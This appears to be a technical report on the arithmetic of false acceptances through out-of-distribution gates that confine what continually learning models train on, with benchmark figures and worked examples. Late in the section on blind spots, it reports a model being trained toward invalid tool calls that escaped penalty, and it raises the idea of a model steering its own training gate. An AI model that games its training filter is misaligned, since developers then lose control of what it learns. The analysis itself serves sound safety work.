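# How false acceptances through an out-of-distribution gate add up over long deployments

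## The gate, its two errors and how large they are

Most machine-learning models stop learning when their developers release them, but a continual learner keeps adjusting its parameters to the examples it receives in use. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, give the usual reasons for continual learning. New families of malware keep appearing, self-driving cars encounter cities and weather that weren't in their training data, and retraining a model from scratch at every change takes too much time and computing.

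A model that trains on every input it receives also learns from inputs nobody meant it to learn from. For example, a chest X-ray model that keeps training on the scans a hospital sends it will receive some spoiled exposures and pictures of the wrong body part. The model has no correct label for these scans, so it assigns one of its existing labels, and if it then trains on that label, it learns the mistake. A developer may also want to limit what a model becomes able to do, such as by letting a language model keep improving at science in general without learning the details of making pathogens more dangerous. In both cases, the developer can confine learning to a domain with a gate, which is a detector with a threshold that decides whether the model may train on an input. Inputs that belong to the domain are in-domain, and all others are out-of-domain.

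### From input to update

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, set out a mechanism that fits nearly every gate. An input x arrives. A scoring function g turns it into a single number, g(x), with higher numbers for inputs that look more like the domain. The gate compares that number with a threshold λ. If g(x) is above λ, the learner updates on the input. If not, the system discards the input or hands it to a human expert. (Their own system guards a classifier's predictions, not its training, but the rule is the same.)

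Gates differ mainly in the score they use. A confidence score comes from the learner's own output, such as the highest probability that a classifier gives to any class it knows. A low maximum suggests that the input is out of distribution. A distance score measures how far the input lies from known examples in the network's internal representation. *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) uses the average distance to the nearest few training examples. A third option is a separate classifier trained on labelled examples from both sides of the boundary. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for text on hazardous biology.

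The first two kinds of score are computed from the network that is learning, so every update to the learner also changes the gate. Gupta and colleagues, who tested more than 450 pairings of continual-learning methods and detectors, warn that the techniques for preserving old knowledge can significantly alter the representations a detector depends on. An error rate measured on release day may therefore not hold after later updates.

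### Two errors and a confusing name

A gate can go wrong in two ways. It can accept an out-of-domain input, which is a leak, or it can reject an in-domain one. Three quantities describe the situation:

- β, the false-acceptance rate, is the probability that g(x) > λ when x is out-of-domain.
- a, the in-domain acceptance rate, is the probability that g(x) > λ when x is in-domain. The false-rejection rate is 1 − a.
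- π, the base rate, is the share of out-of-domain inputs in the stream that reaches the gate.

The base rate of out-of-domain inputs depends on where the gate is deployed, not on the gate itself. Doorenbos and colleagues model the input stream as a mixture, with a fraction π out-of-domain and 1 − π in-domain, and point out that the setting also determines which kinds of out-of-domain inputs appear. A system that reads X-rays will receive botched scans far more often than ocean or telescope images, and how many botched scans it receives depends on the scanner and the operator's skill.

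Raising λ lowers both β and a. Developers usually have plenty of in-domain data but few or no out-of-distribution samples, so they choose the λ that accepts a fixed share of in-domain inputs, typically 95%. This fixes a but not β. Suppose in-domain scores follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of about 2.36 accepts 95% of in-domain inputs. If out-of-distribution scores have the same spread but a mean of 0, as in an illustration by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the gate accepts 0.9% of out-of-distribution inputs. If their mean is 3 instead, the same threshold accepts 74% of them, even though the in-domain data is unchanged. Collecting a small out-of-distribution sample before release does not solve this problem, because the out-of-distribution inputs that arrive later may be of a different kind.

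Readers looking up β in the literature will find "false positive rate" used for both of the gate's errors, because papers differ on which inputs they count as positive. Vishwakarma and colleagues count in-domain inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is β. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used benchmark, counts out-of-domain inputs as positive. Under that definition, the standard metric "FPR@95" is the share of in-domain inputs that the gate wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of out-of-domain inputs. In this report's notation, that is 1 − a at β = 5%.

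### Unfamiliar inputs and foreign ones

Nearly all of this research is called "out-of-distribution detection", though a distribution is not quite the same as a domain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways inputs can differ from the training data. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label stays the same, as when text is typed instead of handwritten. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

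For a learner confined to a domain, the first kind of input is in-domain and often more useful than another familiar example. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a blurry photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog. When they added such altered images to the in-domain side of the test, every current detector had serious trouble. A gate that rejects whatever looks strange keeps out the examples that continual learning is meant to use.

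The gate falsely accepts an out-of-domain input when it looks like an in-domain one. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them, and it can confidently label an aeroplane that happens to show some of those features. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats. A standard distance score ranked in-domain images above dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, meaning that it correctly ordered a random pair of one in-domain image and one dog about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

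Their explanation is that a confidence score measures doubt between known classes and a distance score measures unusual features, so neither directly measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. To support this, they used larger networks and trained a linear classifier on the internal features of both in-domain and out-of-domain images, an advantage no real gate of this type has. On the harder image sets, even that classifier could not separate the two cleanly, and no choice of λ helps where the features overlap.

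### Error rates on images

Vishwakarma and colleagues cite β values of 60 to 96% at 95% in-domain acceptance, taken from the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark. A gate that accepted 95% of inputs at random would have a β of 95%, so a gate at the top of that range does no better than chance. Given the confusion over "positive" and the definition in the benchmark's later version, the range is better treated as a rough estimate than a measurement.

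Newer and more clearly defined figures come from Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Their in-domain material is ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, set each threshold to keep 95% of in-domain images, and recorded the best detector's β on each set of outsiders. A selection:

| Out-of-domain set | Images | Cleaned of in-domain images | β of the best detector |
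|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | no | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | no | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | yes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | yes | 18.8% |
| SSB hard | 49,000 | no | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | no | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | yes | 65.0% |

These numbers are biased in both directions. Some images in the older sets do show an ImageNet class, and counting a gate's correct acceptance of them as errors makes β too high. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled cleaned samples from eleven older sets and got a β of 12.2%, against a plain average of about 23% for the eleven originals, although the mix of images differs, so the gap is only suggestive. Reporting the best of 21 detectors makes β too low, because that detector was chosen after the results were known. An operator has to pick one beforehand and will usually do worse.

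The last row is the most worrying. Human checkers had accepted all 655 of its images as members of an ImageNet class, but a closer review found that they belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that was originally labeled an electric ray. More than half show close relatives of an in-domain class. Better networks help only a little. The best detector on ResNet50, a much older and smaller classifier, accepts 80.2% of the images, and the best on any of the eight supervised networks still accepts 64.4%.

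Recent improvements have mostly been on the easy cases. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and score an image by how much better it fits the names of in-domain classes than a long list of other words. On OpenOOD's far sets, whose images are easier to tell from ImageNet's, their error rate is 16.96%, compared with 68.54% for MCM, an older method that uses only the in-domain names. On the near sets, their error rate is 65.43%, compared with 79.02% for MCM. These rates treat in-domain as the positive class. The near sets are SSB hard and NINCO, for which the table's rates of 33.1% and 16.9% average 25%, so a larger network trained on the in-domain labels lowers the error rate more than a better scoring method does.

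Knowing the outside classes helps even more. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried the word-list approach on their hard set. When a language model wrote the list by naming near relatives of every in-domain class, the best β was about 51%. When they supplied the true names of the outside classes instead, it fell to 6.0%. This qualifies the pessimism of Li and colleagues, because it shows that models like CLIP largely have the information needed to reject these images. The gate also needs a description of the outside classes, and nobody has a complete one in deployment.

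Results on one network also don't carry over to another. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports that SCALE, a recent score that adjusts the network's internal activations, has an average error of 36.09% on DenseNet-121 and 98.68% on EfficientNet-b0, both common image networks. The second figure is worse than random acceptance. A plain confidence score has errors of 64.56% and 67.13% on the same two networks, which is poor but stable.

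The lowest β in any of these tests is 0.40%, which Xu and colleagues obtained on nature photographs. A gate with a β of 0.1% at 95% in-domain acceptance would accept only a quarter as many out-of-domain inputs. A β of 60% is ordinary for out-of-domain inputs close to the boundary. If 1% of a stream of 10 million inputs is out-of-domain, a gate would wrongly accept 100 inputs on average at a β of 0.1% and 60,000 at a β of 60%.

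### A filter for text

O'Brien and colleagues filter a language model's training data before training begins. Their gate's domain is everything except biology that could help with weapons. The gate has two stages. The first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms and sends any document containing two or more of them to the second. There a text classifier scores the document in chunks, and the filter discards the document if any chunk scores above a low threshold of 0.0105, or roughly one per cent.

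The operating point of 98.21% recall at 44.02% precision describes the blocklist alone, not the two stages together. "Positive" here means a document to remove, so recall is the share of hazardous documents that the blocklist catches, and β is 1.8%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that were hazardous. Calculating the value of a from it also requires the make-up of the test set, which had 10,809 hazardous documents and 19,521 harmless ones. The blocklist must have flagged about 13,500 of the harmless ones, so a is only 31%.

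The test set is harder than the real stream, so that result overstates how badly the gate would do in use. Most of the harmless documents in the test set are either general biology papers or web documents that O'Brien and colleagues picked because the blocklist had flagged them. On the actual pretraining corpus, 91.58% of documents pass the blocklist, so a is at least that high there.

The same choice of web documents inflates the recall. The hazardous ones had already triggered the blocklist, so it could not miss them. Without the web documents, recall is 98.02%, precision is 58.28% and β is 2.0%. That β applies to scientific papers and to machine-written versions of them as lectures, exams and articles. The test excluded hazardous web pages that avoid the listed vocabulary, so the true β on web text may be much higher.

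With the second stage added, a document enters training if it clears either the blocklist or the classifier. The classifier therefore restores some harmless documents that the blocklist flagged, but it can also let in hazardous ones, and it cannot catch any that the blocklist missed. In the final phase of training, where O'Brien and colleagues compared the two designs, the share of documents removed fell from 9.36% with the blocklist alone to 4.96% with both stages. If the classifier missed one in twenty of the hazardous documents that reached it, β would rise from 2% to about 7%.

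## How a small error rate adds up over millions of inputs

A false-acceptance rate (β) is the probability that a gate accepts a given out-of-domain input, but a gate in a long deployment screens millions of inputs. In the last section's stream of N = 10 million inputs, 1% are out-of-domain (π = 0.01), and the threshold accepts 95% of the in-domain ones (a = 0.95). Comparing a strict gate with a β of 0.1% to a benchmark-like gate with a β of 60% shows how false acceptances accumulate over this stream.

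A base rate of 1% is plausible. The 655 out-of-domain images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected make up 1.3% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

### Counting leaks when errors are independent

Suppose that inputs arrive at random and that an error on one input makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely. Each input is then a leak with probability πβ, and the expected number of leaks over N inputs is

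Nπβ.

For the strict gate this is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 100 leaks. For the benchmark-like gate it is 60,000.

The chance that a given input is not a leak is 1 − πβ, so the chance of at least one leak in N inputs is

1 − (1 − πβ)^N.

With the strict gate, πβ is 1 in 100,000. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 10,000 inputs, 63% after 100,000 and 95% after 300,000. After all 10 million inputs, at least one leak is practically certain.

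The mean wait for the first leak is 1/(πβ), or 100,000 inputs for the strict gate and 167 for the benchmark-like one. Half of all deployments with the strict gate would have their first leak within about 69,000 inputs, while a few would run several times longer than the mean. If inputs are independent, a clean run doesn't change the expected wait, so a strict gate that has gone 100,000 inputs without a leak still has a mean wait of another 100,000.

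The total is much more predictable. Because leaks are rare and independent, their number closely follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the expected total. For the strict gate that is 10, so about 95% of deployments would end with between 80 and 120 leaks. For the benchmark-like gate it is about 245, and the range is 59,500 to 60,500. As long as π and β stay constant, the expected total grows in proportion to N without limit. The lifetime total is finite only if the leak rate falls fast enough or the stream of inputs ends.

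### From inputs to updates

A learner usually collects a batch of accepted inputs and adjusts its parameters once for the whole batch. The chance that a batch contains a leak depends on the contamination share c, which is the share of leaks among the inputs that the gate accepts:

c = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)a).

Each gate accepts 9,405,000 in-domain inputs from the stream. The strict gate also accepts 100 leaks, so c, the share of accepted inputs that are leaks, is about 0.001%, or 1 in 94,000. The benchmark-like gate accepts 60,000 leaks, so its c is 0.63%, or 1 in 158. An update on B accepted inputs contains at least one leak with probability 1 − (1 − c)^B.

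| Accepted inputs per update | Strict gate | Benchmark-like gate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.03% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 65% | over 99.99% |

With 1,000 inputs per update, the strict gate's stream produces about 9,400 updates. Around 100 contain a leak, nearly always just one. The benchmark-like gate's stream produces slightly more updates, but only about 16 contain no leaks, and the average update contains six.

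Batch size affects how many updates contain a leak but not the total number of leaks. A single leak makes up about 3% of an update on 32 inputs and 0.001% of an update on 100,000. Many continual learners also store past examples and train on them again to avoid forgetting old material, so one leak can enter many updates.

### The volume of a real system

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains models on its users' behaviour. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and runs every time the user types a character or moves the cursor. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model by rewarding suggestions that users accept and penalising those they reject. This method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Rolling out a version and collecting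 the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

At that volume, 10 million inputs arrive in 36 minutes. If 1% of the requests were out-of-domain and a strict gate screened every request, the first leak would come after about 22 seconds on average, and there would be 4,000 leaks a day, or roughly 250 to 330 per training step. The benchmark-like gate would let in 2.4 million a day. These figures only illustrate how quickly a popular product receives even a very large number of inputs. They don't estimate what happens at Cursor, because Jain mentions no domain gate and doesn't give the share of requests used in training.

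Cursor has since extended the approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours and starts from billions of tokens (pieces of words or code) of user interactions. The cycle needs large batches because the signal from users is noisy.

Batches of that size make leak-free updates rare even with a very good gate. If each interaction took 10,000 tokens, a billion tokens would hold 100,000 interactions, and material accepted by the strict gate would contain about one leak per billion tokens. With three billion tokens per cycle, 96% of updates would contain at least one leak.

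Cursor tests each new version of its model for regressions before releasing it. Such tests can reveal leaks that make the model worse at coding, but are less likely to reveal ones that make it better at something outside its domain.

### What changes when errors are related

The inputs in a stream like Tab's are not independent. The model runs at every keystroke, so a user who spends ten minutes on one file generates hundreds of nearly identical inputs. If a gate wrongly accepts one of them, it will probably accept most of the others too.

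Clustering doesn't change the expected number of leaks. Let X_i equal 1 if input i is a leak and 0 if it isn't, so the number of leaks is the sum of the X_i. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are dependent. If the N inputs have an average leak probability of πβ, the expected total is therefore Nπβ.

The spread is different, because the variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of inputs:

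Var(ΣX_i) = Σ Var(X_i) + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(X_i, X_j).

If acceptances are independent, every covariance is zero and the second sum disappears. If similar inputs tend to pass together, the covariances are positive. Each may be tiny, but their sum can still be large because the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs in the example form about 5 billion pairs.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs arrive as 100 groups of 1,000 near-copies, spaced evenly through the stream. For each group, the strict gate either accepts all the copies, with probability 0.1%, or rejects them all. The expected total is still 100 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 100 leaks, but about 90% of deployments would have no leaks and the rest would have at least 1,000. The standard deviation rises from 10 to 316.

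The other formulas also fail. Under independence, at least one leak in 10 million inputs is nearly certain, but here the probability is just under 10%. The mean wait for the first leak grows from 100,000 inputs to about 100 million, and that leak comes with 999 more. If the copies arrive one after another and the learner updates on 1,000 inputs at a time, they could fill an entire update. Independent leaks through the strict gate would almost never account for more than one of the 1,000 inputs in an update.

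Most gates will fall between independence and this extreme. If inputs come in groups of m and the acceptance decisions within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times its value under independence. For groups of 1,000, a correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11 and raises the strict gate's standard deviation from 10 to 33.

Leaks can also be concentrated in one topic without changing the spread of the total. Suppose the out-of-domain inputs cover 100 equally common topics, and the gate always rejects 99 of them but accepts 10% of inputs on the remaining one. Its average β is still 0.1%, and the expected total is still 100. If the inputs arrive independently, the standard deviation is still 10. But the learner gets about 100 examples of a single topic, whereas an even error rate would have given it about one example of each.

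The total now also depends on how common that one topic is. If it became ten times as common, the expected number of leaks would rise to 1,000, while the share of out-of-domain inputs in the whole stream would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

### Blind spots in published tests

Real detectors' error rates are very uneven, though not quite as lopsided as in that example. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built the NINCO image set, checking by hand that no picture showed anything from an ImageNet class. They reported β separately for each of its 64 out-of-domain classes. Their best detector used Mahalanobis distance, which here is the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for how the training data vary. On a vision transformer, a common type of image network, its average β was 27.5% when it accepted 95% of in-domain images.

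The class rates behind that average span almost the whole possible range. The gate accepted no images from at least seven classes, but it accepted 97.8% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often misclassifies as sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts (confused with bagels) and 73% of the chicken quesadillas (confused with burritos). If all 64 classes were equally common in a stream, the 16 worst would supply about two-thirds of the false acceptances, and the 29 with a β below 10% would supply only about 5%. Equal shares are an assumption because, as Bitterwolf and colleagues point out, nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts a system may encounter in use.

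Adding a second gate helps less than the average error rates suggest, because different networks wrongly accept some of the same inputs. The same distance score on ConvNext, another image network, had an average β of 49.6%. If the two gates' errors were independent, an out-of-distribution input would get past both only 14% of the time. Requiring both gates to accept an input would keep out nearly all of some classes, such as long-tailed silverfish, of which the transformer accepted 8% and ConvNext 92%. But ConvNext accepted every fur seal, so the pair would let in the same 97.8% as the transformer alone.

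Error rates also vary widely from one image dataset to another. Zhang and colleagues sorted OpenOOD's sets for ImageNet into near and far by how hard detectors found them, which guarantees some gap between the groups but doesn't determine its size. The table shows how many leaks would result, at the rates Xu and colleagues report for their detector, if the 100,000 out-of-domain inputs came equally from the five sets.

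| Set | Group | β | Leaks from 20,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB hard | near | 69.96% | 13,992 |
| NINCO | near | 60.90% | 12,180 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 32.30% | 6,460 |
| Textures | far | 18.17% | 3,634 |
| iNaturalist plants | far | 0.40% | 80 |

The average β over the five sets is 36%, and the two near sets account for 72% of the false acceptances. An image from SSB hard is about 175 times as likely to pass the gate as a plant image from iNaturalist.

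Mislabelled test images account for part of that difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from SSB hard and found that 41.6% of the clear cases showed something from an ImageNet class. If the detector correctly accepted 95% of these in-distribution images, its β on the images that are truly out of distribution would be about 52%, still far above its β on plants.

The detector in this table also breaks the independence assumption, even if the inputs themselves are independent. When it classifies an image as an outsider with high confidence, it adds a description of that image to the list it compares later images with. Its chance of accepting a fur seal can therefore depend on which images it has already processed, and a single β measured on a fixed test set reflects only one possible sequence of earlier images.

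A broken camera could plausibly produce the extreme case of near-identical copies. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested detectors on simple artificial images that any good gate should reject, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera fault or a covered lens could produce. ConvNext with the Mahalanobis score accepted all of them, even though its training included a large additional set of images. The vision transformer rejected them all with that score, but with the ViM score it rejected every black image and accepted every white one. A camera stuck on white at 30 frames a second would send a gate using the vision transformer with ViM 1,000 out-of-domain inputs in about 33 seconds, and the gate would accept them all.

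ViM's average β on NINCO was 32.6% with that transformer, and the problem can't be seen from that average. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the error rate for every class and the number of simple tests that a detector fails. An operator can then look up the error rates for the kinds of input their system is likely to receive.

Blind spots matter even more when somebody is looking for them. Zhang and colleagues note that existing detectors are easy to defeat with deliberately altered inputs, and a user who finds an input that gets through can send a thousand variations of it. The leak rate then depends on how persistent that user is and can't be predicted from a benchmark average.

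A model can also come to influence what enters its own training data. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Training then pushed the model towards making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. Like a domain gate, Cursor's rule determined which interactions the model learned from. Training could similarly push a model to influence a domain gate's decisions wherever the text the gate scores includes the model's own output.

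## How the share of out-of-domain inputs and the threshold set the leak

A gate's error rates give the probability that it accepts an input already known to be in-domain or out-of-domain. A developer looking at the accepted data needs the reverse, the probability that an accepted input is out-of-domain. This is the contamination share c, and the last section's formula for it is Bayes' rule. Of N inputs, the gate accepts an average of Nπβ leaks and N(1 − π)a in-domain inputs, and c is the fraction of these accepted inputs that are leaks.

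Dividing the leaks by the accepted in-domain inputs gives the odds of contamination, which split into two factors:

c / (1 − c) = [π / (1 − π)] × [β / a].

The factor β/a is a property of the gate. It is about 0.001 for the strict gate, which cuts the odds of contamination about 950-fold, and 0.63 for the benchmark-like gate, which cuts them only 1.6-fold. The other factor, π/(1 − π), depends on the deployment and can't be measured by testing the gate. Because c depends on both factors, the same gate can produce training sets with very different levels of contamination in different deployments.

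| Base rate π | c with the strict gate | c with the benchmark-like gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.63% |
| 10% | 0.012% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 39% |

A low contamination share is therefore weak evidence that a gate works. With the benchmark-like gate and a base rate of 1%, 99.37% of the accepted data is in-domain, but 99% of the stream was in-domain before gating.

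If the domain is rare, even a very good gate can accept mostly wrong inputs. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives a worked example of collecting web text in an uncommon language, which accounts for 10,000 of 100 billion pages. A classifier accepts 99% of those and 0.01% of all others, so its β is a tenth of the strict gate's. It collects 9,900 correct pages and 10 million wrong ones, and c is 99.9%. *FineWeb2* (2025), on building training text for many languages, warns for the same reason that precision on a balanced test set does not carry over to a web crawl. It adds that the false-acceptance rate is often low for a distinctive language, but that a rare language with a widespread close relative is a problem because the classifier mistakes the relative for it.

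### An old problem in computer security

The same arithmetic applies to detecting computer intrusions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

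The journal version of 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical small computer installation that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, make the base rate 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure is still 58%, so the detection rate matters little. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to ignore them all by then.

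An alarm in intrusion detection corresponds to a rejection by a domain gate, so the result applies most directly to rejected inputs. In the running example, the strict gate rejects 99,900 out-of-domain inputs and 495,000 in-domain ones, so only 17% of its rejections are correct, compared with 7.5% for the benchmark-like gate. These false rejections are a serious burden for any system that sends rejected inputs to a human expert. The same arithmetic makes the detector look better on accepted inputs. Axelsson noted that when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm nearly always means nothing is wrong, however poor the detector is.

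Detectors with equal accuracy on a balanced test can also perform very differently in use. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested detectors of AI-generated images on 2,000 faces, half of them synthetic. Their ensemble and its best single member both classified 94.7% of the images correctly. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate what share of flagged images would be synthetic in streams with fewer synthetic images. At 1% synthetic, the share is 57% for the single detector and 13% for the ensemble, and at 0.1% it is 11% and 1.4%. The ensemble's share is lower because it wrongly flags 6.6% of real photographs, about nine times as many as the single detector, and a balanced test gives these errors little weight.

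The AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one, does not depend on the base rate. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, left it out of their results because it tends to look optimistic when anomalies are rare. They instead plotted average precision against the proportion of out-of-distribution inputs, so an operator can read off the value at the proportion closest to that of their own stream.

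### One detector on three pools

Nearly all such figures are calculations, because in a real deployment nobody knows which accepted items are false. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, studied a case where they could check. Their detector was meant to find the moments when official economic announcements moved the price of E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on an index of large American companies. It accepted a candidate time if the price moved far enough in two minutes. They could tell which accepted items were false because the institutions publish the dates of their announcements.

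They ran it on three pools of candidate times. The first was the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every candidate was real. The second was the first Friday of each month, when the American jobs report usually comes out. The third was for inflation reports, whose dates vary more, and included every business day from the sixth to the sixteenth of the month.

| Pool | Candidates | Real events among them | Accepted | False items | False share of accepted |
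|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 0.0% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 81.7% |

Huang and colleagues use π for the share of true events, but for gates π is the share of inputs that should stay out. Under the gate definition, the three pools have base rates of 0%, 18% and 89.5%. The last column is c in both notations.

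The detector's precision (1 − c) varied from 1.000 and 0.910 on the two cleaner pools to 0.183 on the inflation dates. Bayes' rule predicts 0.177 for the inflation dates, an error of about 3%. Averaging the precision from the two cleaner pools predicts 0.955, which is 422% too high. Pooling all the results gives a false share of 59%, which does not match any of the three datasets.

The 3% error is somewhat optimistic, because the calculation used the detector's acceptance rate for real events from the same pool it was predicting. An operator starting a new deployment would have to use a rate measured elsewhere, and the rate varied between pools. By the published counts, the detector accepted 90% of the real events at Federal Reserve meetings but only about two-thirds in the other pools. With the average of the two cleaner pools' rates, Bayes' rule predicts a precision of about 0.20, an error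 of around 12%. That is still a far better forecast than 0.955, but the variation means that a and β are stable for a gate only as long as the kinds of input stay the same. This agrees with the large differences between image classes in the last section.

The detector also had a bug that made it accept 36% of ordinary times. It compared the price movement over two minutes with the typical movement over one second, without correcting for the longer period. Testing on the Federal Reserve's calendar didn't reveal the bug, because the calendar contained no ordinary times. In a simulation where 2% of candidates were real, the faulty detector had a precision of 5%, while a corrected one with an apparently similar threshold reached 88%. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation on a pool of almost only true items is "close to no evidence" about a pool where true items are rare. A developer who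 tests a gate only on in-domain data likewise gets a good estimate of a but no estimate of β.

Knowing c would not be enough to work out how much harm the false items do. After quality checks, 61% of the events on the detector's list were false, but the price moved less around them, so they carried only about 48% of the weight in the average market response. In a plain average, they lowered the estimated price response five minutes after an announcement from 2.53 to 1.65 basis points (hundredths of a percent). But when Huang and colleagues divided the response by the typical size of later price movements, the false items raised the result from 0.271 to 0.317, because they also reduced the divisor.

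These results come from one kind of detector on one financial contract. Bayes' rule holds for any gate, but the 81.7% false share is specific to that detector and that pool.

### The threshold that costs least

The common practice of accepting 95% of in-domain inputs ignores the base rate and how much harm each error does. Another common measure is the "detection error", which DeVries and Taylor (2018) report in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. It is the lowest average of the two error rates at any threshold, and it weights them equally, as if half the stream were out-of-domain. DeVries and Taylor note that papers seldom discuss how to choose a threshold, and suggest the one with the lowest detection error on a small out-of-distribution sample. Without such a sample, they substitute in-domain examples that the classifier gets wrong, which gave a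 stricter threshold in all their tests. Both methods assume a base rate of 50%.

A rule that includes the base rate and the costs is easy to derive. Let C_L be the cost of a leak and C_R the cost of wrongly rejecting an in-domain input. Let p_in(s) and p_out(s) be the probability densities of a score s for in-domain and out-of-domain inputs. For inputs with score s, the expected cost of accepting is proportional to π·p_out(s)·C_L, and the expected cost of rejecting to (1 − π)·p_in(s)·C_R. The gate should accept when rejecting would cost more, which is when

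p_in(s) / p_out(s) > π·C_L / ((1 − π)·C_R).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the score is for an in-domain input as for an out-of-domain one. The right side contains only the base rate and the losses assigned to errors.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general version for a classifier that can decline to answer. Their score adds the classifier's expected error on the input, so the system may also reject an in-domain input it would probably get wrong. That term would suit a learner that trains on its own labels. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a related rule whose constants also depend on the costs and the proportion of in-domain inputs.

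The example from the first section shows how far the threshold can move. In-domain scores are normal with mean 4 and out-of-domain scores are normal with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio is then e^(4s − 8), and the best threshold is

λ = 2 + ¼ ln[π·C_L / ((1 − π)·C_R)].

The table gives the result for 10 million inputs.

| π | Cost of a leak, in wrong rejections | λ | β | In-domain inputs rejected | Expected leaks |
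|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 114,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.85 | 20% | 0.08% | 19,700 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 7.8% | 500 |
| 1% | 850,000 | 4.26 | 0.001% | 60% | 1 |

If an operator cares equally about both errors, a lower share of out-of-domain inputs is a reason to relax the gate. When that share, π, falls from 50% to 1%, the threshold that minimises total mistakes falls from 2 to about 0.85, and β rises from 2.3% to about 20%. At π = 1%, a threshold of 2 would produce about 2,300 leaks and 225,000 wrong rejections, while 0.85 produces 19,700 leaks and only 8,100 wrong rejections.

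Few people who want to confine a learner would treat a leak and a wrong rejection as equally bad. If one leak is as bad as 1,000 wrong rejections, the optimal threshold rises to about 2.58 and β falls to about 0.5%. An operator who adopts the conventional threshold, 2.36 here, also implicitly assumes a ratio. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold is optimal only if a leak is about 410 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and at 0.1% only if it is about 4,100 times as bad.

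Suppose the operator wants only one expected leak in the whole run. With 100,000 out-of-domain inputs, β must be 0.001%. The threshold is then higher than the average in-domain score, and the gate rejects about 60% of in-domain inputs, or 6 million of them. Even with only one leak expected, the chance of at least one is still 63%.

The strict gate in the running example separates the domains better than these scores do. With means four standard deviations apart, a β of 0.1% would leave a at 82%. Keeping a at 95% at that β would require a gap of about 4.7 standard deviations, and meeting the one-leak target at the same a would require a gap of 5.9.

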